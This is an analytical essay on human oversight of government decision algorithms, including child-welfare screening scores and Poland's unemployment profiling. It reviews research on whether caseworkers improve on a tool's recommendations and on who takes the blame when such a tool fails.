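Australia's Ombudsman and Senate both want someone to have the power to change the aged care tool's result. Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks governments rely far too heavily on powers of this kind. His argument, in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), has four steps:

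1. Governments permit risky tools on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People often can't do this well, so the condition prevents little harm.
3. The condition still reassures the public, so agencies can use tools that they would otherwise have to fix or give up.
4. When a tool does harm, the blame falls on the employee who was there to catch the mistake.

He concludes that before an agency uses a tool, it should have to show that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

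### What the policies promise

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores (the Allegheny tool and those used in criminal justice). He found three approaches to human oversight.

Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions that software makes alone. Green objects that these restrictions change nothing in the most controversial cases, because a person already makes the final decision. In other cases, an agency can get around them by having someone click "approve".

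Fourteen documents stress staff discretion, including all ten on risk scores. Allegheny County, for instance, said its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own judgement. Green answers that people often use this discretion badly. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so locked up more people.

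The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to overrule the tool, understand how it works and weigh all the other evidence. Green doubts that agencies can achieve this, because in some studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Most of the argument depends on the second step, and much of Green's evidence for it comes from courts, police forces and laboratories. He acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many of their tool's errors, so caseworkers may be better reviewers than judges, at least in some offices. But Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not fix a tool that is unjust when it works correctly, for example because it extends surveillance of the poor. Good quality control would only make such a tool harder to oppose.

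### How the promise protects a bad tool

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges sentencing offenders to consult a score that predicts rearrest, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show it to a judge if it may not change any.

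Green sees a similar problem wherever an agency defends a tool by pointing to overrides. He thinks that if an agency expects its staff to correct a tool often, or if the tool leaves out something important, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This seems too strict for home care, since no questionnaire could cover everything that might matter to Mrs Novak, and a suggestion of nine hours might still be a useful start. Green would answer that people who see a score give more weight to whatever it measures, often without noticing.

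Agencies can also change how they describe a tool when it is criticized. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the result only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Governments still rely on the approach Green criticized. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop*, finds that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy, from the White House's framework to state bills. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, says the most persistent myth in the field is that this safeguard preserves accountability, because the human often comes in only at the end, after others have set the system's objectives and limits.

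### Who takes the blame

Green's last step draws on Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

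Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public learned of these accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. If she is right that operators are blamed mainly after a sudden, highly publicised accident, call screeners are more exposed than benefits officers. A wrong payment may go undiscovered for years, while a child's death makes the news at once, and reporters will ask who dismissed the earlier call. A screener who expects this has a reason to follow a high score even when she thinks it is wrong.

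Green describes a case in which a facial recognition system led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed the investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Australia's aged care assessors are in a similar position to the investigators, since they vouch for the answers that produce a result they can't change.

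Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not court rulings. Human operators may also face legal risk. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) reports a concern in medicine that the nearest human operator is often the easiest person to sue. One medical study therefore advised that, until product liability law changes, health services should use only tools that present information without recommending anything.

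Institutions can also blame the machine. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) objects that a computer has no moral agency, so blaming it lets the responsible people or companies escape accountability. In both cases, the managers who chose the tool avoid explaining why they chose it.

### Proof before use

Green would make those managers justify their choice in a written report before a high-stakes tool goes into use. They would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", which would rule it out however accurate the tool was. If not, the role of the software would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

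| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy tool | Software decides most or all of it | People decide, with the tool involved only where rigorous research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool involved only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

A tool counts as trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for the task at hand and outsiders can examine its code and training data. The tests must be stricter when the stakes are higher. Dutch child benefit would probably fall in the top left of the grid, and decisions to remove a child clearly belong on the right. But a government can change how much discretion a decision needs by rewriting the law, as Australia did for home care. The grid offers no way to judge whether that was a good idea.

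*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns the social science idea of validity, roughly whether a measure captures what it is supposed to, into questions to answer before anyone builds a tool. Agencies can use these questions to test the prediction itself. In Allegheny, answering them would have meant considering early on whether a court-ordered removal is a good stand-in for danger to a child.

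If people and software are to share a decision, Green also wants evidence that they do it well together. Developers would test how they work together on lay volunteers first, because that is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. After adoption, the agency would keep checking, for instance by comparing overrides across racial groups. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the tool together before use.

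The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must explain a surveillance technology at a public meeting and get the city council's consent. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and justifies its final version in light of them. This is a much weaker check because the agency still makes the decision.

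### From first idea to retirement

Approval before launch can't catch a fault that appears three years later. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) therefore want oversight to begin before an agency decides to use AI and to continue through purchasing, testing and daily use until the tool is retired. They wrote the report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates who fight benefit cuts caused by technology.

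Institutional control would involve benefit recipients and their advocates, the staff who use the tool and the developers who build it. Recipients know things the others don't. If software has matched a woman's file with a stranger's bank account, she can see immediately that the account isn't hers. The report recommends giving recipients formal powers to reject a tool, or at least to demand information from the agency and its contractors. Agencies should pay them for this work without counting the money against their benefits. The usual 30 days for public comment may be too short for a system that took years to develop.

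Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also sensibly divide responsibility for correcting errors. If a tool regularly allots too little care to people with cerebral palsy, as in Arkansas, senior staff should fix the tool instead of leaving front-line workers to correct every case. If overrides suddenly become rare, someone should find out why. An agency that falls behind on reviews should consider presuming applicants qualify, and it should always be able to return to a process run by people alone.

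The report offers limited evidence for its recommendations. It cites Green for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, although he found that most research suggests the opposite. Elsewhere it summarises that research more accurately, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which kind of oversight works best in benefits. Its recommendations are plausible, but they rest largely on the experience of advocates, officials and recipients and have not been tested in the way Green demands of agencies.

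### A model for social work

*AI Governance in Social Work* (2026) lists five characteristics of social work that matter for AI. Clients may have no choice about taking part, like the many families who never asked a child protection agency for help. Decisions can change a life and are often irreversible. The work depends on relationships, professionals must use discretion when the right course is morally uncertain, and many clients belong to marginalised groups.

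The paper argues that frameworks designed for companies and routine public services assume conditions that don't hold in social services. For example, a complaints procedure may work well for a dissatisfied customer, but a mother under investigation may fear that complaining will count against her.

The proposed model uses the "triple mandate" of the social work theorist Silvia Staub-Bernasconi. Du Plessis-Schneider (2024) explains in *Bridging human rights and social work education* that social workers have obligations to the client, to the state and the agency, and to their profession's own scientific and ethical standards, which include human rights. The model sets minimum requirements across all three for transparency, ways to contest a decision, and redress. It mainly requires that the profession stay independent enough to mediate between the agency's power and the client's rights. A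 social worker who thought a score was harming a family could then presumably appeal to her profession's standards as well as her own opinion.

The profession doesn't seem ready for this role. The University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) reports that the main American organizations for social workers and social work education have been slow to give guidance. The Moritz Center's *AI SW Survey Report* (2026) still lists profession-wide ethical guidance and more say for social workers in how agencies adopt AI among its priorities. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* reports that the lack of a national framework in England left many social workers and employers unsure how they could use AI.

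### Tools to refuse outright

Some critics would reject certain tools without running the tests. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), researchers held seven workshops with 35 people who had personal experience of American child protection, worked in it, or both. The researchers asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all, and argued against the current risk models. Participants wanted data tools that would examine the agency instead of the family, advise professionals when not to report parents, or direct help to families before a child was harmed.

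Thirty-five people can't represent everyone affected, and refusing the score leaves the screener's own biases in place, such as the racial gap in Allegheny's investigations before the tool was introduced. Green answers this kind of objection by arguing that an agency that rejects a tool can still reform the process in other ways.

Luis Frota of the International Labour Office argues on different grounds in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) that predictions may inform a decision about entitlement but must never be the decision itself. He argues that a prediction is only a probability, so some errors are certain, and people in need will bear them as late, reduced or refused payments. He has no such objection to fixed formulas, such as the one behind Portugal's online calculators, which citizens can use to work out their own benefits.

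A ban on prediction would not prevent every disaster, as Frota's own example from Serbia shows. A welfare registry launched there in 2022 excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, often because of old or misclassified data. The records counted cars long since sold for scrap, and in one case treated a funeral donation as income. The system also limited social workers' freedom to make home visits, which could have exposed such mistakes.

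Many benefit recipients would probably support refusal. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI only slightly and left their basic opposition unchanged. An agency is therefore unlikely to win them over by offering an appeals form.

### When the institution fails

Institutions make mistakes too. Australia's health department trialled its aged care tool before relying on it, and the Ombudsman still criticised how it ran the system. Green could answer that the department never tested whether removing the assessor's judgement was safe. But under his scheme, someone would have to force a government to run that test, and the Senate's vote has not yet restored any overrides.

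Democratic approval may also protect an unpopular minority poorly, because most voters will never meet a child protection investigator and might approve a harsh tool. This is a good argument for limits that agencies can't vote to remove, and for giving recipients powers of their own, though even those powers can disappear. While Amsterdam was developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, it consulted a council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. According to openresearch.amsterdam, that council no longer existed as of 2024.

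Amsterdam shows that an institution can abandon an AI tool. The city spent three years on research and development, then piloted Smart Check from April to August 2023. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists three kinds of impact assessment and gives September 2023 as the end date. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the abandoned project.

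Three years is a long time to spend on a tool that never went into regular use, and smaller agencies lack the resources to do the same. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a tool reduces its caseworkers' error rate from 10% to 8%. In a simple trial, it would need about 3,200 cases decided with the tool and another 3,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experienced staff would also have to determine the right answer in all 6,400. Meanwhile, the agency would keep using the old process, with its usual errors, without requiring it to pass a similar test.

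Green limits the cost by requiring proof only for high-stakes uses. A full trial of a tool that sorts attachments would waste money. But skipping the proof can also be expensive. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put Michigan's liability at $75 million after the state used a faulty system to detect unemployment fraud.

None of this gets Mrs Novak the thirteen hours of care she needs now, even if an audit finds that the home-care tool is right for 97% of applicants and next year's questionnaire asks whether a relative is about to leave. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to monitor single decisions as well as the whole system. Green doesn't want to abolish individual review either, but doubts that a reviewer who steps in afterwards will usually improve the result, because people are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's output. But Mrs Novak's reviewer can help her without judging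 the algorithm, as long as the reviewer finds out that the daughter is moving abroad and has the authority to act on it.

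## Whether caseworkers improve on the tool's output

Supporters of advisory tools expect caseworkers to correct the software's mistakes more often than they spoil its good results. Green doubts this, and the case for binding tools rests on the assumption that they can't. The disagreement is empirical, and researchers have studied it mainly at American child abuse hotlines.

### Why an override rate proves nothing

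Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and caseworkers override 60. If 30 of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation and the other 30 replace a right one with a wrong one, 100 decisions are still wrong. The agency could truthfully report that its staff overrode 6% of recommendations and caught 30 errors, even though their review did not reduce the total number of errors.

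A better measure is the net gain, which is the number of errors caught minus the number of correct results undone. The same 60 overrides can produce very different net gains:

| Wrong recommendations replaced | Right recommendations replaced | Net gain | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 30 | 70 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 54 | −48 | 148 |

One in ten of the tool's recommendations is wrong, so caseworkers who picked 60 to override at random would get the result in the last row. Caseworkers in the middle row are five times better than that at finding errors, but they still don't improve on the tool's output, because more than half of their overrides would have to be right.

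This sum gives all errors equal weight. If missing a child in danger did five times as much harm as a needless investigation, caseworkers could order four needless investigations for every endangered child they found and still reduce total harm.

To calculate whether caseworkers improve on the tool overall, researchers need to know which decisions were right, and in child protection they usually don't. If a screener dismisses a report, nobody visits the family to check. If she orders an investigation and the child stays safe, the investigation may have been unnecessary or may have protected the child. A score can also influence her before she decides, and a count of overrides would not show that.

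Researchers compare what happens to families under different arrangements: caseworkers alone, caseworkers with the tool and, at least hypothetically, the tool alone. Complementarity means that caseworkers and the tool do better together than either would alone. This seems to be uncommon. In a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do well when the people alone outperformed the AI.

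### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the best test so far, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The county's tool predicts the same outcome as Allegheny's, on the same 1-to-20 scale, but it relies mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation.

Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. When a household first came up, software assigned it at random to have its scores shown to the team or hidden. The household kept that assignment if somebody reported it again. The final sample had 4,681 children.

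Teams did not have to look at the score or follow it. They wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and probably looked at it in more. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through the state's hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the team had access to scores, or about 0.03 fewer per child than the control group's average of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The 90% confidence interval is a reduction of 2% to 39%.

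An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers had preregistered the six measures but not the way they combined them. The number of children with extremely high index values fell by about 60%, or roughly 20 children, but the researchers hadn't preregistered that test either.

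Earlier versions of the paper reported a 29% fall in injury admissions. The current version leaves out 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that didn't use the tool, which may explain some of the change in the estimate. Quoting 29% now overstates a result that was already uncertain.

Two findings are still reasons to take the effect seriously. All six hospital measures moved in the right direction. Also, for 11% of the children in the tool group, the score was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up, and those children fared much like the control group. However, the trial found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again, and it was too small to detect a plausible change in removals.

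### How the teams used the score

The teams were about as likely to investigate children with low scores as children with high scores, with or without the tool.

Teams chose better which families to visit when they could see the scores. Children in the reports they dismissed came to less harm afterwards than children in reports that teams dismissed without scores. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The investigators normally didn't know the score, so they are unlikely to have found more injuries just by looking harder.

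The teams' notes contain a hint of how this happened. When teams had the score, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely by about the same amount to use words that distinguish new events from old ones. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the current call. The benefits came almost entirely from difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The researchers can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's past would have worked as well.

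The results for particular groups are much less certain. In the control group, average harm was higher among Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families than among other children. The estimates suggest that the tool narrowed these gaps by 55% to 82%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four groups, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a statistical software command.

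The tool may also have reduced needless investigations of Black families. Without it, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with such scores. With it, the gap almost disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had about 23 children. The effect was not significant in the version of the test that the researchers had registered in advance.

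The teams worked in favourable conditions for human judgement, with training, a supervisor in the room and about 20 minutes per report. A screener working alone through a long queue may benefit much less from the same number.

### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial shows that the tool probably improved the caseworkers' decisions. It can't show directly that the caseworkers improved on the tool, because no group used the score alone to make decisions, which state law prohibited. Under that law, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, and a long history doesn't justify one if the new allegation isn't of abuse or neglect.

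Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened. First, they ranked the control group by score and imagined that the county had investigated the top 30%. They calculated the harm to each child as follows:

- If the team and the score agreed, they used what really happened to the child.
- If the team investigated but the score would have dismissed the report, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
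- If the team dismissed the report but the score would have led to an investigation, they reduced the harm the child suffered by an assumed benefit of investigating.

The second assumption strongly favors the score, because it treats every investigation that a team ordered against the score as useless. The size of the benefit in the third case is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values. For any benefit below one standard deviation, teams with the tool still did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Larger benefits are unrealistic, since even children the county removed from home differed from the others by only about half a standard deviation.

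The paper's abstract says that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. The results support only the weaker claim that there is no evidence the score alone would have done better, even on assumptions that favour it.

The second estimate concerns a milder policy, in which the county would force teams to investigate the reports with the highest scores. If teams were wrongly dismissing such reports, many of those children should later have turned up in hospital. Without the tool, many did, and harm among dismissed children with a score of 20 was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, harm among the children they dismissed was only 0.1 above. These teams seem to have found most of the endangered children in this group, so forcing them to investigate the rest would have gained little. This weakens the case for defaults like Allegheny's,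 although the drop from 0.6 to 0.1 also narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

The researchers could estimate the effect on investigation rates with fewer assumptions. Relying on the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

All of this is weaker evidence than the trial. Random assignment made the two groups of children alike, so little besides the tool or chance could explain a later difference between them. The first estimate depends on a guess about what investigations would have done for children who never had one, and it assumes the same benefit for every child. The second needs less guesswork but is based on a small number of children who had one particular score. Both also compare the teams with a fairly weak alternative, since a county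 that wanted to automate would presumably build a model that took account of the new allegation.

Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the tool's developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand. But the trial is part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan helps lead, and her centre handled the random assignment.

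### Smaller effects in two other counties

Vaithianathan herself co-wrote a less encouraging study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026). It examined a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created something like an experiment.

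Teams with the tool investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports, but no more high-risk ones. They also sent more low-risk families to a gentler assessment, which ends without a formal finding against the parents. The effects were small and faded over time, even as teams consulted the score more often. They may have learned from it, or they may have looked at it out of habit without changing their decisions.

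The study is weaker than its size suggests. It draws on about 130,000 records, but the main regressions use only 6,845. The researchers say in the abstract that they compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, but they say in the limitations section that they couldn't do this, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning and afternoon meetings apart in the earlier period. This is a serious gap. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but part of any contrast could be due to the mix of calls varying by time of day.

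Haim and Vaithianathan also report that following the score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. They suggest that agencies could make investigation the default for high scores, much as Allegheny does. But the model was designed to predict removals, which was not the teams' task. Hospital records are a fairer test because predicting them was not the task of either. On that test, Grimon and Mills found little to gain from such a rule.

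Wildeman's transcripts, in which caseworkers seldom changed their minds, come from Douglas County, Colorado, and cover 41 meetings and 207 reports. Only some of the teams had access to the score. The four researchers, none of whom helped build the county's tool, found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team planned to dismiss a report of physical abuse but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about dismissing a report of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the child.

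Caseworkers found middling scores uninformative. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The screen also showed how often children with each score ended up in care, which would have explained the score, but the teams never discussed those percentages. A linked randomised trial found that caseworkers with the tool investigated slightly more high-risk reports. Because of disruption during the pandemic and the way the researchers assigned families, the trial could not detect effects on children's health.

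Timing may explain part of the contrast between the two Colorado counties. In Douglas County, teams looked at the score only after agreeing on a decision, and by then they mostly explained away surprising scores. Grimon and Mills's teams saw the score before deliberating, so it could influence their discussion. Hiding a tool's estimate until the caseworker has formed her own view protects her from anchoring, but it may also make the estimate useless. Neither study tested the effect of the order directly, and the counties also differed in other ways.

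### What Allegheny's records add

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared Allegheny County's actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The researchers also had figures from the 19 months before the county began using the tool. They excluded reports that the county was legally required to investigate.

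| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (imaginary) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Caseworkers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The score alone would have produced more than twice the gap that caseworkers produced with its help. A cut-off of 15 makes the score look worse than most other cut-offs would, but the caseworkers' gap was smaller than the score's at every cut-off from 10 to 20. The main finding held when the researchers repeated the analysis on an updated dataset that the county sent them later.

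Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool with reducing racial gaps. Their finding and that of Cheng's group could both be right, because the two studies use different comparisons. Cheng's group compared caseworkers who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse's group compared them with caseworkers before the tool was introduced. The table is consistent with both findings. Its before-and-after figures are crude, because the county also began investigating more children of both races, but Rittenhouse's group accounted for risk and found smaller gaps in later steps as well, including removals.

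Rittenhouse's group, which included two of the tool's developers, reported findings favorable to the tool. Cheng and colleagues, who relied on the county for data but analyzed it independently, reported findings favorable to the caseworkers. This pattern is less troubling than it might be because the findings don't conflict.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. If Black children in the county were more often in real danger, perhaps because more of their families were poor, equal rates of investigation would leave some of them without help. Cheng's group accept this, and they also found that the score was better than caseworkers at predicting the outcomes its developers had trained it to predict. But caseworkers said in interviews that they were trying to judge something else, so it's unclear how much of their apparent inaccuracy was real.

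A software fault allowed a more direct test of whether caseworkers notice errors. For about the first year and a half, the tool displayed wrong scores for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that caseworkers were less likely to go along with a displayed score when it was wrong. Green is presumably referring to this finding when he concedes that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Chouldechova has also published research on the tool with its developers.

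A "wrong" score in that study is one that differs from what the model should have calculated. A screener who has just read a family's file has a fair chance of noticing such an error. A correctly calculated score that is misleading about a particular child is much harder to notice, and the study doesn't measure how often caseworkers notice one. The fault also makes the comparison by Cheng's group harder to interpret, because they used the corrected scores. In some cases where caseworkers seem to have rejected the score, they had seen a different number.

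### When advice helps, and when it harms

The mixed results may all have the same explanation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how a person combines her own information with a machine's estimate. In the model, the tool's benefit is the value of the new information it provides, minus the damage she does by using it badly. If the damage exceeds that value, she would be better off without the tool.

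A common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. A caseworker reads that a family has had ten earlier reports and becomes worried. She then sees that the tool gave the family a score of 19 and becomes more worried, although the score is high because of the same ten reports.

In a simplified version of the model, a caseworker and a tool both estimate the danger to a child from a number of equally informative facts. She knows h facts and the tool uses a facts. A share λ of the tool's facts are ones she already knows. Alone, her expected squared error is 1/h and the tool's is 1/a. If she treats the tool as an independent second opinion, her expected squared error becomes

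1/(h + a) + 2λa/(h + a)²

The second term is the price of counting shared facts twice. With eight facts in the caseworker's head, the results look like this:

| Facts the tool uses | Of these, already known to her | Error, caseworker alone | Error, tool alone | Error, caseworker with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
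| 16 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.069 |

In the first and third rows, the caseworker and the tool together are more accurate than either alone. In the second row, the tool adds no new information and makes her less accurate. In the last row, the tool has all the information she has and more, so its advice helps her a great deal, but the tool's estimate is most accurate without her input.

The formula also implies that even a weak tool's advice always improves on her unaided judgement if she already knows less than half of the tool's facts. All the harm comes from her mistake, because a caseworker who understood exactly which facts went into the score could discount the ones she had already considered and would never do worse with the tool than without it. This is a good argument for telling screeners what the score contains, which Allegheny's screeners often didn't know.

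The tool helped in the Colorado trial, although the teams could have looked up nearly everything behind the score. That should have made the overlap large and the tool useless or harmful. But a fact counts as overlap only if the caseworker has taken it in, and few people can absorb a long, disorganised family file in 20 minutes. The teams also knew that the score summarised the past and left out the new allegation, so they were less likely to count the past twice. In Douglas County, teams reviewed the family's history before they saw the score. They made a game of guessing it and expected a high number whenever the history was long. Because they could roughly predict the score, they had little to learn from it.

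The model assumes that the caseworker and the tool are estimating the same thing, which is only partly true when a screener is judging present danger and the tool's score predicts removal.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if tools keep improving and people don't learn to use them better, the tool alone will eventually perform best. They treat the overlap as roughly constant only while the tool draws on the same kind of information. In the Colorado trial, the agency deliberately kept the tool's information narrow, so the caseworkers had information that the tool lacked. A language model could now read the call notes too. This would probably make the score more accurate, but it would also remove the teams' main advantage, and we can't tell from the trial how much they would add without it.

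## Whether caseworkers can review in practice

Caseworkers in job centres and benefits offices often lack the time and the colleagues that the Colorado teams had, and the tool's result may take effect unless they change it. Polish job offices worked under such a rule for five years, and researchers, auditors and a court examined how it worked in practice.

### How Poland sorted its unemployed

Training places and subsidised jobs were scarce in Poland. In 2011 fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people got onto any programme of this kind. About 90% of the unemployed belonged to some group with legal priority, so in practice caseworkers chose whom to help. The labour ministry wanted more say over that choice, and from May 2014 every job office had to assign each unemployed person to one of three profiles. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, gives the share of people in each:

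| Profile | Meant for | Help available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who could find work themselves | Job offers, and other help only in justified cases | 2% |
| II | People who needed support | Almost everything the office offered | 65% |
| III | People far from the labour market | A few special programmes, which many offices hardly offered | 33% |

The profile was based on 24 questions in a questionnaire. The software answered eight from the person's registration record. For the other 16, the caseworker interviewed the person and matched each response to a fixed list of answers. Most questions accepted only one answer, so a man who had registered both to find work and to get health insurance had to have one "main" reason.

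Poland's constitutional court describes the scoring in its *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018). Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between zero and eight points on one of two scales, which measured distance from the labour market and readiness to work. Little education, long unemployment and no independent job search scored highest. The software added up the points, compared the totals with fixed cut-offs and recommended a profile. The ministry kept the formula secret because it feared people would learn which answers to give.

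Nobody had tested whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding a job. Officials had set the cut-offs to put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. They later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which they expected to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. The line between profiles II and III therefore partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its budget, and a caseworker who wondered whether profile III was right for a client had little to check it against.

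People in profile III no longer had to look for work, but they also lost access to the ordinary programmes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely than others to be placed there. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, explains that the questionnaire eventually circulated online, and that some people who wanted to be in profile III chose answers that would make the office lose interest in them. They needed the registration for health insurance or social assistance, and staff suspected some of them of working off the books.

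### Why caseworkers rarely changed the profile

The profile was a default that the caseworker could change, but only by entering a detailed justification in the file. Early official figures showed that caseworkers changed less than 1% of profiles, and later research found that the share stayed under 4%.

Poland's low override rate is unlikely to mean that the tool was nearly always right, for two reasons. First, in a 2016 ministry survey, 45% of the 327 job offices that replied said profiling did not help them direct support better, while about 35% found it useful. Second, offices differed widely in how often they changed profiles. The Trybunał Konstytucyjny complained that nobody had complete, current data on overrides, but it cited a 2015 survey of 35 offices by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In some offices, caseworkers changed profiles fairly often and on their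 own initiative. In others, they almost never did, or only if the unemployed person asked in writing. Even offices with similar numbers of clients differed. The formula was the same everywhere and its accuracy can hardly have varied that much between towns, so local practice must explain much of the difference.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why caseworkers who were critical of the algorithm still went along with it. The reasons they found were mainly in policy and organisation. The policy was ambiguous, and local managers interpreted it for their staff. The software let superiors monitor what staff did, and working conditions affected how freely staff could disagree.

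Money may also have mattered. Flaszyńska reports that offices earned bonuses for getting people into work, and that poorly paid staff came to see these as a kind of extra monthly salary. The bonuses led staff to focus on clients who were easy to place. A caseworker who moved someone from profile III to profile II would have had to write a justification and would then have had a harder client to place.

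Caseworkers could also influence a profile without overriding it. They translated each person's words into the listed answers, so they could sometimes choose the answers that led to the profile they wanted. The override rate therefore understates their influence, but the ministry could not learn from these corrections because they left no record.

Even an open override could help only to a limited extent, because it moved a person from one fixed package of help to another, and 88% of the offices in the survey thought the packages were wrong. Someone who needed one service from profile II and another from profile III could not get both under any profile. More than half of the offices called the system too inflexible.

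### How the system ended

The Polish Commissioner for Human Rights challenged profiling before the constitutional court, which ruled in June 2018. The court accepted that the law offered no separate appeal against a profile. It struck down a different provision because parliament had let a ministerial regulation determine which personal data the offices could use. The government had twelve months to respond. The court noted how little anyone knew about overrides, but its ruling did not depend on whether caseworkers really controlled the result.

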